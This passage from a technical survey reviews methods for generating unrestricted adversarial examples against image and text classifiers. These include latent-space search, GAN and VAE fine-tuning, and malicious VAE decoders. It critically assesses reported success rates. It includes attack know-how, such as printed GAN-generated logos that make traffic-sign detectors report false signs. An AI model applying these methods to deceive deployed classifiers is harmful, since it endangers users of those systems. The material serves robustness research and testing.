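The margin term, weighted by $\lambda_1$, deals with the repeated images. A coordinate can move up to $\epsilon$ from its starting value without penalty, and each unit beyond that adds $\lambda_1/d$ to the loss. The limit is soft, since a coordinate can still move further if doing so lowers the rest of the loss by more than the added penalty. Most of the MNIST runs against certified or adversarially trained networks used $\lambda_1$ of 50 or 100, and all of them used $\epsilon=0.1$. In a latent space of 100 dimensions, moving every coordinate by 0.1 shifts the vector by a distance of 1, about a tenth of its typical length. Staying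 this close to an ordinary draw should also help keep the image recognisable, because the generator was trained on such draws.

The label term, weighted by $\lambda_2$, is meant to stop the generator from drawing the wrong class. If an image meant to be a 3 starts to look like an 8, $c$ becomes less confident that it is a 3 and the loss rises. This works only if $c$ and $f$ make different mistakes, which Song and colleagues hypothesize. If both networks misclassify the same clear 3 as an 8, the label term pushes the search away from a real error of $f$.

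In all the MNIST runs, $\lambda_2$ was zero, so keeping the intended label depended entirely on the generator and on staying near $z^0$. The runs on SVHN (house numbers) and CelebA (photographs of celebrities' faces) used $\lambda_2=100$. Song and colleagues don't compare runs with and without the label term on the same dataset, so that term's contribution is unknown.

For an untargeted attack, any wrong answer will do. The fooling term then uses whichever wrong class $f$ considers most likely.

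### Adding noise, and ordinary attacks as a special case

A generator can produce only certain images, and the classifier may have weaknesses just outside that set. Song and colleagues therefore also tried a noise-augmented attack, which adds a small adjustable pattern to the decoded image:

$$x = g(z,y) + \epsilon_{\text{noise}}\tanh(\tau).$$

The array $\tau$ has one entry per pixel value. Because $\tanh$ stays between $-1$ and 1, the noise changes each pixel value by at most $\epsilon_{\text{noise}}$. Descent updates $z$ and $\tau$ together. The loss is the same as before, but it is computed on the noisy image.

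Perturbation attacks come out of this formula if a lookup table replaces the generator. Let $z$ be a whole number and let $g(z,y)$ return the $z$-th test image of class $y$. Drawing $z^0$ at random then amounts to picking a test image. Now let $\lambda_1$ grow without limit and set $\lambda_2=0$. Any other whole number is at least 1 away from $z^0$, outside the margin, so the cost of switching to another image becomes infinite. Only $\tau$ can still change, and the attack becomes

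$$\min_\tau\; -\log f\big(t \mid x_0 + \epsilon_{\text{noise}}\tanh(\tau)\big).$$

This method searches for a change of at most $\epsilon_{\text{noise}}$ per pixel value that makes $f$ output $t$. A targeted PGD attack has the same aim, but it enforces the limit with projection instead of $\tanh$.

The argument that the noise doesn't change the true label depends on $\epsilon_{\text{noise}}$ being small. It was 0.03 for SVHN and CelebA but 0.3 for MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. A digit may still be readable with that much noise, but people can see the noise.

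### Results against certified classifiers

Song and colleagues first attacked two certified MNIST classifiers, one by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang and the other by Kolter and Wong. For each classifier, they made 1,000 untargeted images per digit without added noise and had crowd workers label them by majority vote. People gave the intended label to 86.6% of the images that fooled Raghunathan's classifier and to 88.8% of those that fooled Kolter and Wong's.

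Song and colleagues call these figures success rates, but they measure the share of images that were valid among those that had fooled the classifier. The figures don't show how many starting points the attack had to try, so they can't be compared with the failure rates from plain sampling.

The rates were between 80.8% and 96.8% for nine of the digits, but only 48.3% and 57.3% for the digit 1. About half of the supposed 1s that fooled a classifier didn't look like a 1 to people, perhaps because a single stroke can't change much before it becomes something else.

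The certificates put the error under attack at no more than 35.0% for Raghunathan's classifier and 5.8% for Kolter and Wong's. An attack with "88.8% success" doesn't contradict the 5.8% bound, which means that at least 94.2% of the test digits are certified against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel value. To break a certificate, an attacker would have to find a misclassified image within that distance of a certified digit, and a newly generated digit is usually further away than that from all of them. The percentages also have different denominators, because 5.8% is a share of test images and 88.8% is a share of images selected for fooling the classifier. Song and colleagues say explicitly that the defence isn't broken. Their result shows that certificates around test images leave many recognisable digits uncovered.

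An attacker could also fool these classifiers by giving PGD a larger perturbation limit. With limits of 0.31 and 0.2, PGD succeeded 86.0% and 83.5% of the time, but the changes were easier to see. When people saw an adversarial digit next to a real one, they identified the adversarial digit 92.9% and 87.6% of the time for PGD, compared with 76.8% and 78.2% for the generated images. Guessing would give 50%, so people could often tell the generated digits from real ones too.

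### Results against adversarial training

The next classifiers attacked were adversarially trained and included the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. This time the attacks were targeted, with 100 images for each pair of intended and target classes. The CelebA classifier labels faces as male or female.

| Adversarially trained classifier | Accuracy on original images | PGD success | Latent search, no noise | Latent search, with noise |
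|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The PGD column shows how well each classifier resists small changes. It can't serve as a baseline for the other two columns because PGD could alter each image only by a limited amount and could aim for any wrong class, while latent search could restart until it reached the requested class. The SVHN classifier wasn't very robust even to PGD, so the MNIST and CelebA results are more informative. Adding noise helped on SVHN, hurt on CelebA and made almost no difference on MNIST.

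Song and colleagues also gave the attacker more data than the defender. They trained the generators on all the images in each dataset, including the test images, but trained the classifiers only on the training images.

### How well the images transfer

An attacker without access to the target classifier could make images against another classifier and hope that the target misclassifies them too. To test this, Song and colleagues took the MNIST images made against Mądry's adversarially trained network, kept those that people gave the intended label, and ran five other classifiers on them.

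| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy on search images, no noise | Accuracy on search images, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's network, adversarially trained (the one attacked) | 98.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Same architecture, ordinary training | 99.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.3% | 92.7% | 73.8% |
| ResNet, adversarially trained | 99.4% | 93.7% | 84.9% |
| Raghunathan's certified classifier | 95.8% | 77.1% | 78.1% |
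| Kolter and Wong's certified classifier | 98.2% | 84.3% | 63.0% |

The zeros follow from how the images were selected. Without noise, an undefended network with the same architecture as the target classified 95.1% of the images correctly, so most of them exposed weaknesses of one particular trained network and weren't hard digits in general. Three networks that weren't used in the search also matched the human labels more than 92% of the time, which supports those labels.

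Song and colleagues describe the transfer as moderate. Without noise, the highest error rate was 22.9%, on Raghunathan's classifier. Noise made the images transfer better to every classifier except that one. With noise, the accuracy of Kolter and Wong's classifier fell by 35.2 percentage points, the largest drop in the experiment.

### Searching without gradients

Gradient descent isn't possible with black-box access, and some classifiers, such as random forests, have no useful gradients. *SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) instead uses search methods from software testing that try changes to a latent vector and keep those that improve a score. Its generator is a VAE decoder.

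Only one of SINVAD's two search methods, a form of hill climbing, starts from the prior. It draws each entry of $z$ from $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, then adds a random number to one entry, decodes the result, keeps the change if the score improves, and moves on to the next entry. SINVAD used this method to compare search in latent space with search over raw pixels. The score measured how close the image came to a chosen level of "surprise", meaning how unusual the classifier's internal activations were compared with those on the training data, and not whether the image was misclassified. Both searches reached a similar score, but the pixel search produced something like static and the latent search produced a digit-like shape.

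To find images that change the classifier's answer, SINVAD starts from real test images. A genetic algorithm encodes a test image $x_0$ as a latent vector $E(x_0)$ and creates a population by adding a separate Gaussian noise vector to each copy. It then combines and mutates the latent vectors over many generations, favouring low values of

$$s(x) = \begin{cases}\infty & \text{if } f(x)=f(x_0)\\ |E(x)-E(x_0)| & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

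The score ranks any image that changes the prediction above any that doesn't, and ranks those that do by how close they are to the test image. The added noise has the same spread as the prior, so the population starts out widely scattered and selection pulls it back towards the test image. Until an image changes the prediction, the score can't guide the search, because all images that don't change it score infinity.

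Minimising the distance to $x_0$ also favours images right at the classifier's decision boundary. One published example could be either a 4 or a 9, and Kang and colleagues describe the results as semantically ambiguous. Such an image shows where the boundary lies, but it isn't an unrestricted adversarial example because it has no clear true label.

Boundary images can still be useful for diagnosis. Kang and colleagues ran 1,000 searches for each pair of digits and recorded how often the search changed the classifier's prediction from one digit to the other. They then mixed up some of the labels for 0 and 1 in the training data. As the share of mixed labels grew, the search success rate for that pair rose steadily, but the error rate on ordinary test images reflected the change only once many labels were wrong.

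Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, returned to sampled starting points. They draw a population of latent vectors from $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, decode them with a conditional GAN and evolve them for 400 generations. The better of their two scoring functions is

$$s(z) = 1-(p_1-p_2) + 1-p_y,$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the classifier's two highest probabilities and $p_y$ is its probability for the intended label. Higher is better. This score provides guidance even while the classifier is still right, which SINVAD's doesn't.

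With this score, 35% of the images generated during the search fooled an MNIST classifier and 75% fooled a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The search found about 28% more attacks on MNIST and 36% more on CIFAR-10 than a simpler local search with the same number of evaluations. Success varied widely by class, with 108,399 attacks for digit 3 and only 1,698 for digit 9.

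These percentages should be read with caution because they count every image stored during the search, and later generations descend from earlier ones, so many of the images are probably similar. The score also favours ambiguity. A confident wrong answer, with $p_1$ near 1 and $p_y$ near 0, scores about 1, but an even tie between the intended label and one other class scores 1.5. Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that people could classify all the generated images correctly, but they give no human labelling results. Of the 358,333 airplane images that fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier, 103,491 received a wrong label with a probability above 0.9. These are more likely than the rest to be clear errors, though the generator could still have produced something other than an airplane.

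### Objects that a detector should ignore

All these methods need an image of the intended class, and the generator can get the class wrong. *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models* (Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan, 2020) largely avoids this problem by attacking detectors with objects they should ignore. The detectors locate and label traffic signs in a larger picture, and the objects are company logos drawn by a ready-made GAN. Any sign detected in a logo is an error as long as the logo doesn't look like a traffic sign to people, so the generator doesn't need to produce a requested class.

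The search starts from a random $z$, decodes it into a logo and pastes the logo onto a street photograph. Each step slightly varies the logo's position, size, brightness and smoothness so that the result doesn't depend on one exact placement. Gradient descent then raises the detector's confidence that the picture contains, say, a danger sign. The search succeeds if the confidence stays high for five steps in a row within 2,000 steps.

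Kotuliak and colleagues replace Song's margin with a penalty on the overall distribution of the latent values. They compute the mean $\hat\mu$ and variance $\hat\sigma^2$ of the entries of $z$ and add the KL divergence between a Gaussian with those values and the standard Gaussian. This divergence has the same form as the KL term in VAE training. It contains the sum $\hat\sigma^2+\hat\mu^2$, which equals $\|z\|^2/d$, so the penalty discourages lengths far from $\sqrt d$, the typical length of a draw from the prior. Without the penalty, the logos looked artificial. The penalty doesn't tie $z$ to its starting point, so different starts can end at similar logos.

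The search succeeded in 67% of runs against a detector based on ResNet-101, 76% against one based on Inception v2 and 5% against SSD MobileNet. Unlike Song's figures, these are shares of attempts that fooled the target. SSD MobileNet was a much weaker sign detector, scoring 61.6 out of 100 on the standard accuracy measure compared with 95.1 and 90.6 for the others. It also shrinks each photograph before processing it, which made the gradients harder to use, so the 5% doesn't show that it is safer.

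The ResNet and Inception detectors share much of their design, and 51% to 64% of the logos transferred between them. Transfer rates to or from SSD MobileNet were 17% to 39%.

Kotuliak and colleagues also printed nine logos, each 20 centimetres wide, on office paper and photographed each from six positions. The six logos made against the ResNet and Inception detectors fooled the detector they were made against in 34 of 36 photographs. The three made against SSD MobileNet fooled it in 8 of 18, sometimes with low confidence. Two ordinary logos caused no false detections from any position. The test was small, but it shows that a search in latent space can produce images that still fool a detector when printed and photographed.

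### Starting from a given input instead

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, search a latent space too, but they begin with an existing input. A GAN has no encoder, so they train an extra network, the inverter $I$, to map an input $x$ to a latent vector $z'=I(x)$ from which the generator approximately rebuilds $x$. They then look for the nearest latent vector that changes the classifier's answer:

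$$z^* = \arg\min_{z}\|z-I(x)\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(g(z))\neq f(x).$$

The basic algorithm needs no gradients. It draws $N$ random latent vectors in a thin shell around $z'$, decodes them and queries the classifier with the results. If no prediction changes, the search moves outwards to the next shell. Otherwise it returns the vector closest to $z'$ that changed the prediction.

This search can take many queries. The image experiments used $N=5{,}000$ samples per shell and shells 0.01 thick. For LeNet, a small convolutional network for MNIST, the average distance to an adversarial example was 1.61. Searching from the centre out to that distance would take 161 shells, or about 805,000 queries. Another version of the search starts with a wide range and repeatedly narrows it, and it gave similar results about four times as fast.

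Zhao and colleagues use the distance $\|z^*-z'\|$ to measure a classifier's quality without labels. On MNIST, the average distance was 1.24 for a random forest with 90.5% accuracy and 1.61 for LeNet with 98.7% accuracy. Across 80 neural networks, the more accurate ones also tended to have larger distances.

In Song's attack, the conditional generator sets the intended label, and staying near $z^0$ mainly keeps the results varied. Zhao and colleagues, who have no conditional generator, assume that an input close to $x$ in latent space has the same true label as $x$. They acknowledge that this assumption can fail when the distance is large.

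Their text experiments show that it fails when a small step in latent space changes a sentence's meaning. The task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Given "The man walks among the large trees", the sentence "The man is lost in the woods" is neutral. The search changed it to "The man is lost in a bed", and the most accurate of the three classifiers switched to "contradiction". The search counts this as an adversarial example, but a man in a bed isn't walking among trees, so the classifier's new answer is arguably right.

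The method works better when a rule can check the output. Zhao and colleagues searched for English sentences with two verbs that Google Translate, as of October 2017, translated into German with only one. They found that the translation of "People sitting in a living room eating" left out the verb for eating.

### What is in use in 2025 and 2026

Latent search from sampled starting points now appears mostly in software testing, usually with newer generators. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, use StyleGAN2, a GAN that first converts $z$ into an intermediate latent vector $w$. One of their methods moves $w$ along a straight line towards the average vector $\bar w$,

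$$w' = \bar w + \psi(w-\bar w),$$

lowering $\psi$ from 1 until the classifier's answer changes. This is another form of truncation, which shrinks a vector instead of redrawing its extreme entries. Their other method mixes the latent vector with one from a rival class and uses binary search to find the smallest mixture that changes the answer.

Their targets were small classifiers for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. In each setting they collected 25 images that changed the classifier's answer and had people check them. On MNIST, mixing without truncation took 504 starting vectors and gave 11 images that people accepted as the intended class. Lowering $\psi$ separately for each start until the image passed an automatic check gave 15 accepted images from 161 starts. On CIFAR-10 this adaptive method didn't help much, and a fixed $\psi$ of 0.5 did best, with 16 accepted images from 118 starts.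 Moving towards the average makes images more typical, but it can also produce more errors per starting vector.

*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) also starts from a random StyleGAN vector. It estimates which latent features most affect the classifier's output and changes only those, which avoids a search over thousands of dimensions. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2025) applies gradient search from random draws to diffusion models, optimising the starting noise to fool detectors of AI-generated images. The true label is always known because every image the search produces is AI-generated.

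SINVAD is now used mainly as a baseline. Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, compared it with their own method, LATTE, which encodes a test image and moves its latent vector one step towards the encoding of an image from another class. With the same budget, SINVAD changed a LeNet's answer on MNIST 322 times and LATTE did so 2,982 times. For VGG19, an older ImageNet classifier, the counts were 942 and 6,137. Duan and colleagues count any change from the answer on the original image, and they say that such a change isn't necessarily an error, so the comparison doesn't show which method finds more real mistakes.

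The choice of starting point often depends on the generator. In their 2024 benchmark, Maryam and colleagues encoded labelled test images when they used a VAE, which has an encoder. They gave their conditional GANs a latent vector and a class label instead.

Many attacks still start from a given image, as Zhao and colleagues did. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) encodes a photograph with the VAE from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and changes the latent vector using gradients from a substitute classifier. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) notes that diffusion-based image editing typically gets its starting noise from a reference image instead of drawing it at random.

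*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) points out that this approach may find no adversarial image within a small distance of the original photograph, because a generator can't reproduce every photograph exactly. It proposes taking the visual change produced by moving the latent vector and adding it to the original photograph. An attacker who starts from a random draw doesn't have this problem, because there is no original that the result has to resemble.

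## Training a generator whose samples are already adversarial

Latent search leaves the generator unchanged and takes hundreds of gradient steps per image. An attacker can instead change the generator's weights once, so that ordinary draws from the prior already fool the target classifier. Each draw still takes one forward pass, as in plain sampling, but the classifier can fail on more than 90% of the samples. The attacker needs the classifier only during training.

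Let $\theta$ be the generator's weights. The training objective has the general form

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{z,y}\big[L_{\text{attack}}(f(g_\theta(z,y)),\,y)\big] + \lambda\, L_{\text{keep}}.$$

The attack term falls as $f$'s prediction moves away from the intended label $y$. A generator trained on this term alone can easily minimise it by ignoring $y$ and drawing other classes, which $f$ then labels correctly, so the samples are not adversarial. The term $L_{\text{keep}}$ has to prevent this, and the methods differ mainly in what they use for it.

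### Staying close to the old generator's image

AT-GAN, which Wang and colleagues developed, trains in two stages. The first stage produces an ordinary conditional generator $g_0$. In the second, they copy its weights into a new generator $g$, freeze $g_0$ and the target classifier, and train $g$ to minimise

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[H(f(g(z,y)),\,t)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|g_0(z,y)+\rho-g(z,y)\|_2\big].$$

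The cross-entropy $H$ is small when $f$ is confident in the target class $t$. The second term compares each new image with the one the old generator produces from the same $z$ and $y$. The array $\rho$ is random noise, limited in size and in the number of pixels it affects. On MNIST, $\alpha$ was 2 and $\beta$ was 1.

This is close to a perturbation attack, because the new generator learns to produce the old image and a change to it in a single pass. Wang and colleagues call the results "non-constrained", but their method assumes that every adversarial example lies near some ordinary image. Dunn and colleagues object that the distance term prevents the generator from producing truly unrestricted examples but doesn't guarantee that an example stays within any fixed distance of a realistic image.

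Wang and colleagues also argue that the new images follow almost the same distribution as the old ones. They claim to prove that the KL divergence between the two distributions goes to zero as the largest distance between paired images does. The proof wrongly assumes that a small distance between images implies a small difference between probability densities. If every new image carried a faint pattern that no old image had, paired images would be close together but the KL divergence would be infinite. The pairing does imply a small Wasserstein distance, which measures how far images have to move on average to turn one distribution into the other.

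The attack was tested on four MNIST networks, each with several kinds of training. These are the success rates against the versions trained on PGD-style attacks:

| Network | Error on ordinary digits | PGD | Latent search (Song's attack) | AT-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9% | 5.9% | 84.6% | 91.4% |
| B | 0.9% | 36.2% | 80.7% | 95.6% |
| C | 1.0% | 9.6% | 87.8% | 90.0% |
| D | 1.5% | 81.1% | 44.5% | 99.7% |

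PGD succeeded 81.1% of the time against Network D, which has no convolutional layers, so the network's adversarial training gave little protection even against the attacks it was meant to stop. AT-GAN succeeded against networks with the same kind of training 91.6% to 93.5% of the time on FashionMNIST and 97.8% to 99.6% on CelebA.

Wang and colleagues didn't have people label the images, so these success rates include any samples that show the wrong class. Their indirect evidence that the images show the intended class is a t-SNE plot, which places similar images close together. AT-GAN's digits form separate clusters in the plot, much as real digits do. The clusters would mix if many of the intended 3s looked like 8s, but the plot doesn't show what share of the images have the wrong class.

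The transfer results give a rough upper limit on the share of images that are clear drawings of the wrong digit. If the generator draws a clear 8 instead of a 3, an accurate classifier labels it 8, which counts as a successful transfer. Images made against network A fooled an ordinarily trained network C 65.3% of the time, and three adversarially trained versions of C 24.6%, 27.9% and 17.2% of the time. Clear drawings of the wrong digit can therefore make up little more than 17% of these images, though they may account for some of the apparent transfer. On CelebA, AT-GAN's images fooled adversarially trained versions of a second network 15.4% to 17.6% of the time, compared with 21.5% to 38.8% for images from latent search.

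Once trained, AT-GAN makes 1,000 MNIST images in 0.2 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a one-step perturbation attack, 1.8 seconds for PGD, and at least two and a half minutes for latent search. The large speedup is therefore over latent search. AT-GAN's time excludes training.

Tying the new generator to the old one can at best preserve the old one's quality. *Attack Assessment and Augmented Identity Recognition for Human Skeleton Data* (Zalameda, Witherow et al., 2026; first presented at a conference in 2023) applies AT-GAN to a network that identifies nine people by their walk. The inputs are the positions of 13 joints over three frames, extracted from laser scans. On a quality scale from 1 to 9, real recordings scored about 8.4 and the ordinary generator's samples about 3.9, and the adversarial samples were similar in quality to the ordinary generator's. Few people could judge whose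 walk a generated skeleton shows, so it is hard to show that the network's answer is wrong. Zalameda and colleagues mainly wanted the samples for retraining the network.

### Keeping the discriminator in training

Dunn and colleagues don't compare the new image with the old one. Their generator goes on training against a discriminator that sees the class label, so it may draw anything that passes for a digit of class $y$. For an untargeted attack, their attack loss is

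$$A = \ell_y - \max_{c\neq y}\ell_c,$$

where $\ell_c$ is again the classifier's raw output for class $c$. $A$ becomes negative when a wrong class takes the lead.

Simply adding $A$ to the ordinary GAN loss $R$ ruined the training. To find out why, Dunn and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the gradients of the two losses at each step. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and $-1$ when they point in opposite directions. For random directions in a space with so many dimensions, it would rarely be further from zero than 0.001. In a GAN trained from scratch with both losses, it drifted towards $-1$, so steps that made the images more adversarial made them less realistic, and vice versa.

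Dunn and colleagues first train an ordinary GAN and only then introduce the attack, a procedure they call adversarial fine-tuning. Almost every image seems to have an adversarial example nearby, so a generator that already produces realistic digits probably needs only a modest change to produce realistic adversarial ones. The gradients conflicted much less when they started from a trained GAN.

They also replace the sum of the losses with a product, $s(R)\cdot s(A)$, where

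$$s(u)=\begin{cases}1+e^{u} & \text{if } u\le 0\\ 2+u & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The gradient of this product is

$$s'(R)\,s(A)\,\nabla R + s(R)\,s'(A)\,\nabla A.$$

Once an image fools the classifier by a wide margin, $A$ is well below zero, so $s'(A)=e^{A}$ is close to zero and $s(A)$ is close to 1. The remaining gradient comes almost entirely from the GAN loss, which trains the generator for realism. With a plain sum of the losses, training would keep pushing the image towards an even more confident wrong answer.

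Even so, the share of misclassified images tended to rise quickly to almost 100%, while the images became noticeably unrealistic. Dunn and colleagues therefore use the product at each step only with probability $\mu$, the attack rate, and otherwise use the GAN loss alone. In the main MNIST experiments $\mu$ was 0.1, so about nine steps in ten did not use the target classifier. A higher $\mu$ produces more misclassified images but makes the images less realistic.

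They attacked five MNIST classifiers certified against small changes, including Kolter and Wong's, which Song and colleagues had also attacked. A check of ten generated images suggests that the certificates don't apply to them. Each image differed from every training image by at least 0.84 in at least one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, while Kolter and Wong's certificate covers changes of up to 0.1 per pixel.

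Dunn and colleagues had crowd workers label images for only one of the five certified classifiers, Kolter and Wong's. On average, 80% of the workers' answers for the images that fooled it in the untargeted attack matched the intended label. Song and colleagues' 88.8% for the same classifier came from majority votes, which remove some careless answers. When workers had to pick the generated digit out of ten, with the other nine real, they missed it about half the time, compared with 90% if they had been guessing. When Dunn and colleagues repeated both tests against an undefended network, 90% of the labels matched and workers missed the generated digit 60% of the time.

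Dunn and colleagues also tested five other classifiers on images made to fool Kolter and Wong's classifier. Three of the five agreed with the intended labels more often than people did, and one of these three, a certified network, disagreed on only 9.0% of the images. If a fifth of the images had clearly shown another digit, that network should have disagreed on about that many. Many of the images that people labelled differently were therefore probably hard to read.

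Another certified network misclassified 48% to 68% of the images, depending on which classifier they were made against. It misclassified 48% even of those made against a small undefended network, so it seems to classify generated digits poorly in general. For the remaining pairs, transfer rates ranged from 1.3% to 47.6%. Dunn and colleagues conclude that transfer may depend more on the two networks than on their method.

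### Does fine-tuning make the labels better or worse?

Dunn and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment with the same GAN before fine-tuning, which amounts to plain sampling. Its images fooled Kolter and Wong's classifier far less often than the fine-tuned GAN's did. Of the images that fooled the classifier, 66% had the intended label before fine-tuning and 80% after. In targeted attacks, this share rose from 58% to 80% on average.

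Attacking the classifier improved the labels in these percentages because they cover only the misclassified images. Before fine-tuning, the classifier rarely gets a clear digit wrong, so badly drawn digits make up a large share of its apparent errors. Fine-tuning adds many clear digits that the classifier gets wrong, so the badly drawn ones become a smaller share.

After fine-tuning, the generator probably produces the intended class less often overall. If 1% of draws fooled the classifier before fine-tuning and 90% did afterwards, draws that fool it without having the intended label would rise from 0.34% to 18% of all draws. The 1% and 90% rates are only illustrative, because Dunn and colleagues don't report the actual ones. A tester using a fine-tuned generator still has to discard about one in five of its apparent successes.

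Dunn and colleagues also describe an earlier attempt by Sharif and colleagues to train a generator of adversarial digits in a similar way. Its success rate was 8.34%, which fell to 0.83% when Sharif and colleagues kept only the digits that people were likely to understand.

### From digits to photographs

Fine-tuning can start from any trained GAN. Dunn and colleagues fine-tuned BigGAN, a large generator for the thousand classes of ImageNet, to attack a ResNet-152 classifier. In the untargeted attack, within 40 gradient steps, more than 99% of the generated images fooled the classifier, whereas training BigGAN from scratch takes about 100,000 steps. Targeted attacks were harder, typically taking around 100 steps before more than 10% of the images received the chosen wrong label.

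The images also got worse. The Inception Score typically fell from 70 to 12, roughly a drop from above the best generators of mid-2018 to the level of those from mid-2017. The paper reports this fall after the targeted runs and gives no separate figure for the 40-step run. The score is high when an image classifier confidently assigns each image to one class and the images together cover many classes. Adversarial images may fool that classifier too, so the score can fall further than the visible quality does.

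No one labelled the ImageNet images systematically. The 99% figure is therefore the share of draws that the classifier didn't assign to the intended class, and an unknown number may have been unrecognisable. Dunn and colleagues speculate that longer fine-tuning would restore some of the realism.

They estimate that a fine-tuned generator needs 400 to 2,000 times less computation per image than latent search. The fine-tuned generator needs one forward pass, while latent search takes 100 to 500 steps of four passes each (forward and backward through both the generator and the classifier). As with AT-GAN, this comparison leaves out training, so fine-tuning saves computation overall only when someone needs many examples against the same classifier.

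### Text, where the gradient can't pass through words

Ren and colleagues used fine-tuning to generate film reviews that fool a sentiment classifier. Unlike an image generator, a text decoder outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary and then picks one word. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves that word unchanged, so the classifier's gradient can't reach the decoder.

The Gumbel-softmax method replaces the choice with a weighted blend of words during training. If $\pi_k$ is the decoder's probability for word $k$, its weight in the blend is

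$$w_k = \frac{\exp\big((\log\pi_k+\gamma_k)/\eta\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log\pi_j+\gamma_j)/\eta\big)}.$$

Each $\gamma_k$ is random noise from the Gumbel distribution. Adding this noise to the log-probabilities and taking the word with the largest total is the same as drawing word $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. At a low temperature $\eta$, one weight is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0, so the blend is almost a single word, but it still changes smoothly with the decoder's parameters. The classifier receives the weighted average of the word vectors. After training, the decoder outputs real words again.

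Ren and colleagues first train an ordinary conditional VAE. A text decoder can learn to predict each word from the previous ones and ignore the latent vector, which would make sampling from the prior pointless. To prevent this, they raise the weight of the KL term gradually from 0 to 1 and hide some of the previous words from the decoder. They then freeze the target classifier and train the VAE further with the joint loss

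$$L_{\text{VAE}} + \phi\,L_{\text{adv}} + \sum_k L^k_{\text{disc}}.$$

The adversarial term $L_{\text{adv}}$ rewards the generator when the classifier predicts the wrong sentiment, and $\phi$ sets the term's weight. Each sentiment has its own discriminator, which compares real reviews of that sentiment with generated reviews meant to have it. This pushes the generator to make reviews meant to be positive resemble real positive reviews. A single discriminator without labels could only push them to resemble real reviews in general.

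Over 90% of the generated texts fooled the classifier, compared with 10.3% and 20.1% for the ordinary VAE. Ren and colleagues then tested the discriminators' contribution by removing them.

| Film reviews | Discriminators | Fooled the classifier | Validity | Average negative log-probability per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | yes | 90.2% | 75% | 2.79 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | no | 94.1% | 15% | 7.32 |
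| IMDB | yes | 93.9% | 73% | 2.88 |
| IMDB | no | 94.3% | 12% | 7.41 |

A success rate based on intended labels is similar with and without the discriminators and, if anything, higher without them, even though most of the texts are then invalid. Ren and colleagues explain that the easiest way to make the classifier call a positive review negative is to insert a word like "bad", which changes the sentiment for people too. At least 65% of the Rotten Tomatoes texts generated with the discriminators must have both fooled the classifier and had the intended sentiment, compared with at most 15% of those generated without them.

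Only 100 texts were read per version, so the uncertainty around the 75% is about nine percentage points, which is small compared with the drop to 15%. The last column, which they call perplexity, comes from a separate language model and is higher for less fluent text. If the logarithms are natural, the rise of 4.53 on both datasets means a typical word became about 90 times less probable.

Of a million texts produced by the fine-tuned generator, a little over 70% counted as unique, based on how many four-word sequences a text shared with any other. Training took about one hour on Rotten Tomatoes and three on IMDB, and generating each text then took 0.014 seconds.

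Work on adversarial text has since turned to language models. For example, *AutoPrompt* (2025) describes how to fine-tune a language model to write adversarial prompts for testing image generators.

### A malicious VAE decoder

Some systems place a VAE in front of a classifier, for example to compress sensor data or remove noise. *Man-in-the-Middle Attacks against Machine Learning Classifiers via Malicious Generative Models* (Derui Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) studies an attacker who replaces the VAE's decoder. The encoder $e$ and the classifier are unchanged, and the new decoder turns ordinary encodings into images that the classifier mislabels.

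They train an ordinary VAE, freeze the encoder and retrain the decoder to minimise

$$c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}\ell_i-\ell_t,\;-\kappa\Big) + \|g_\theta(e(x))-x\|_2.$$

The first term decreases until the target class $t$ scores higher than every other class by $\kappa$, and greater confidence does not reduce it further. The second term keeps the decoded image close to the real image $x$, whose label is also used.

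When the attacker had full access to the classifier, targeted attacks succeeded about 98% of the time on MNIST and more than 99% on CIFAR-10. When the attacker had to train against a substitute classifier, the average success rates were about 38% and 58%. Knowing the encoder made almost no difference, because the attacker could first train the decoder on pairs of images and encodings. Each test used 1,000 real images that the classifier labeled correctly both before and after an ordinary VAE reconstructed them.

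No one checked the true labels of the decoded images, and the changes weren't small. The average $\ell_2$ distance from the original was about 3.9 on MNIST, while Dunn and colleagues give 1.5 as typical of perturbation attacks. Part of the 3.9 comes from the VAE's ordinary reconstruction error, which also blurred the CIFAR-10 images.

Derui Wang and colleagues report that their attack is about 10,000 times faster than a one-step perturbation attack, which took 1.88 seconds per MNIST image in their tests. The AT-GAN paper reports 0.3 seconds per thousand images for the same kind of attack. Most of the reported advantage therefore probably comes from how each group ran the perturbation attack.

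The paper lists two advantages of VAEs that would matter for sampling. An attacker can draw latent vectors from a normal distribution to make new examples, and can use latent vector arithmetic to control what they look like. But the experiments don't test either advantage, since they only decode encodings of real images.

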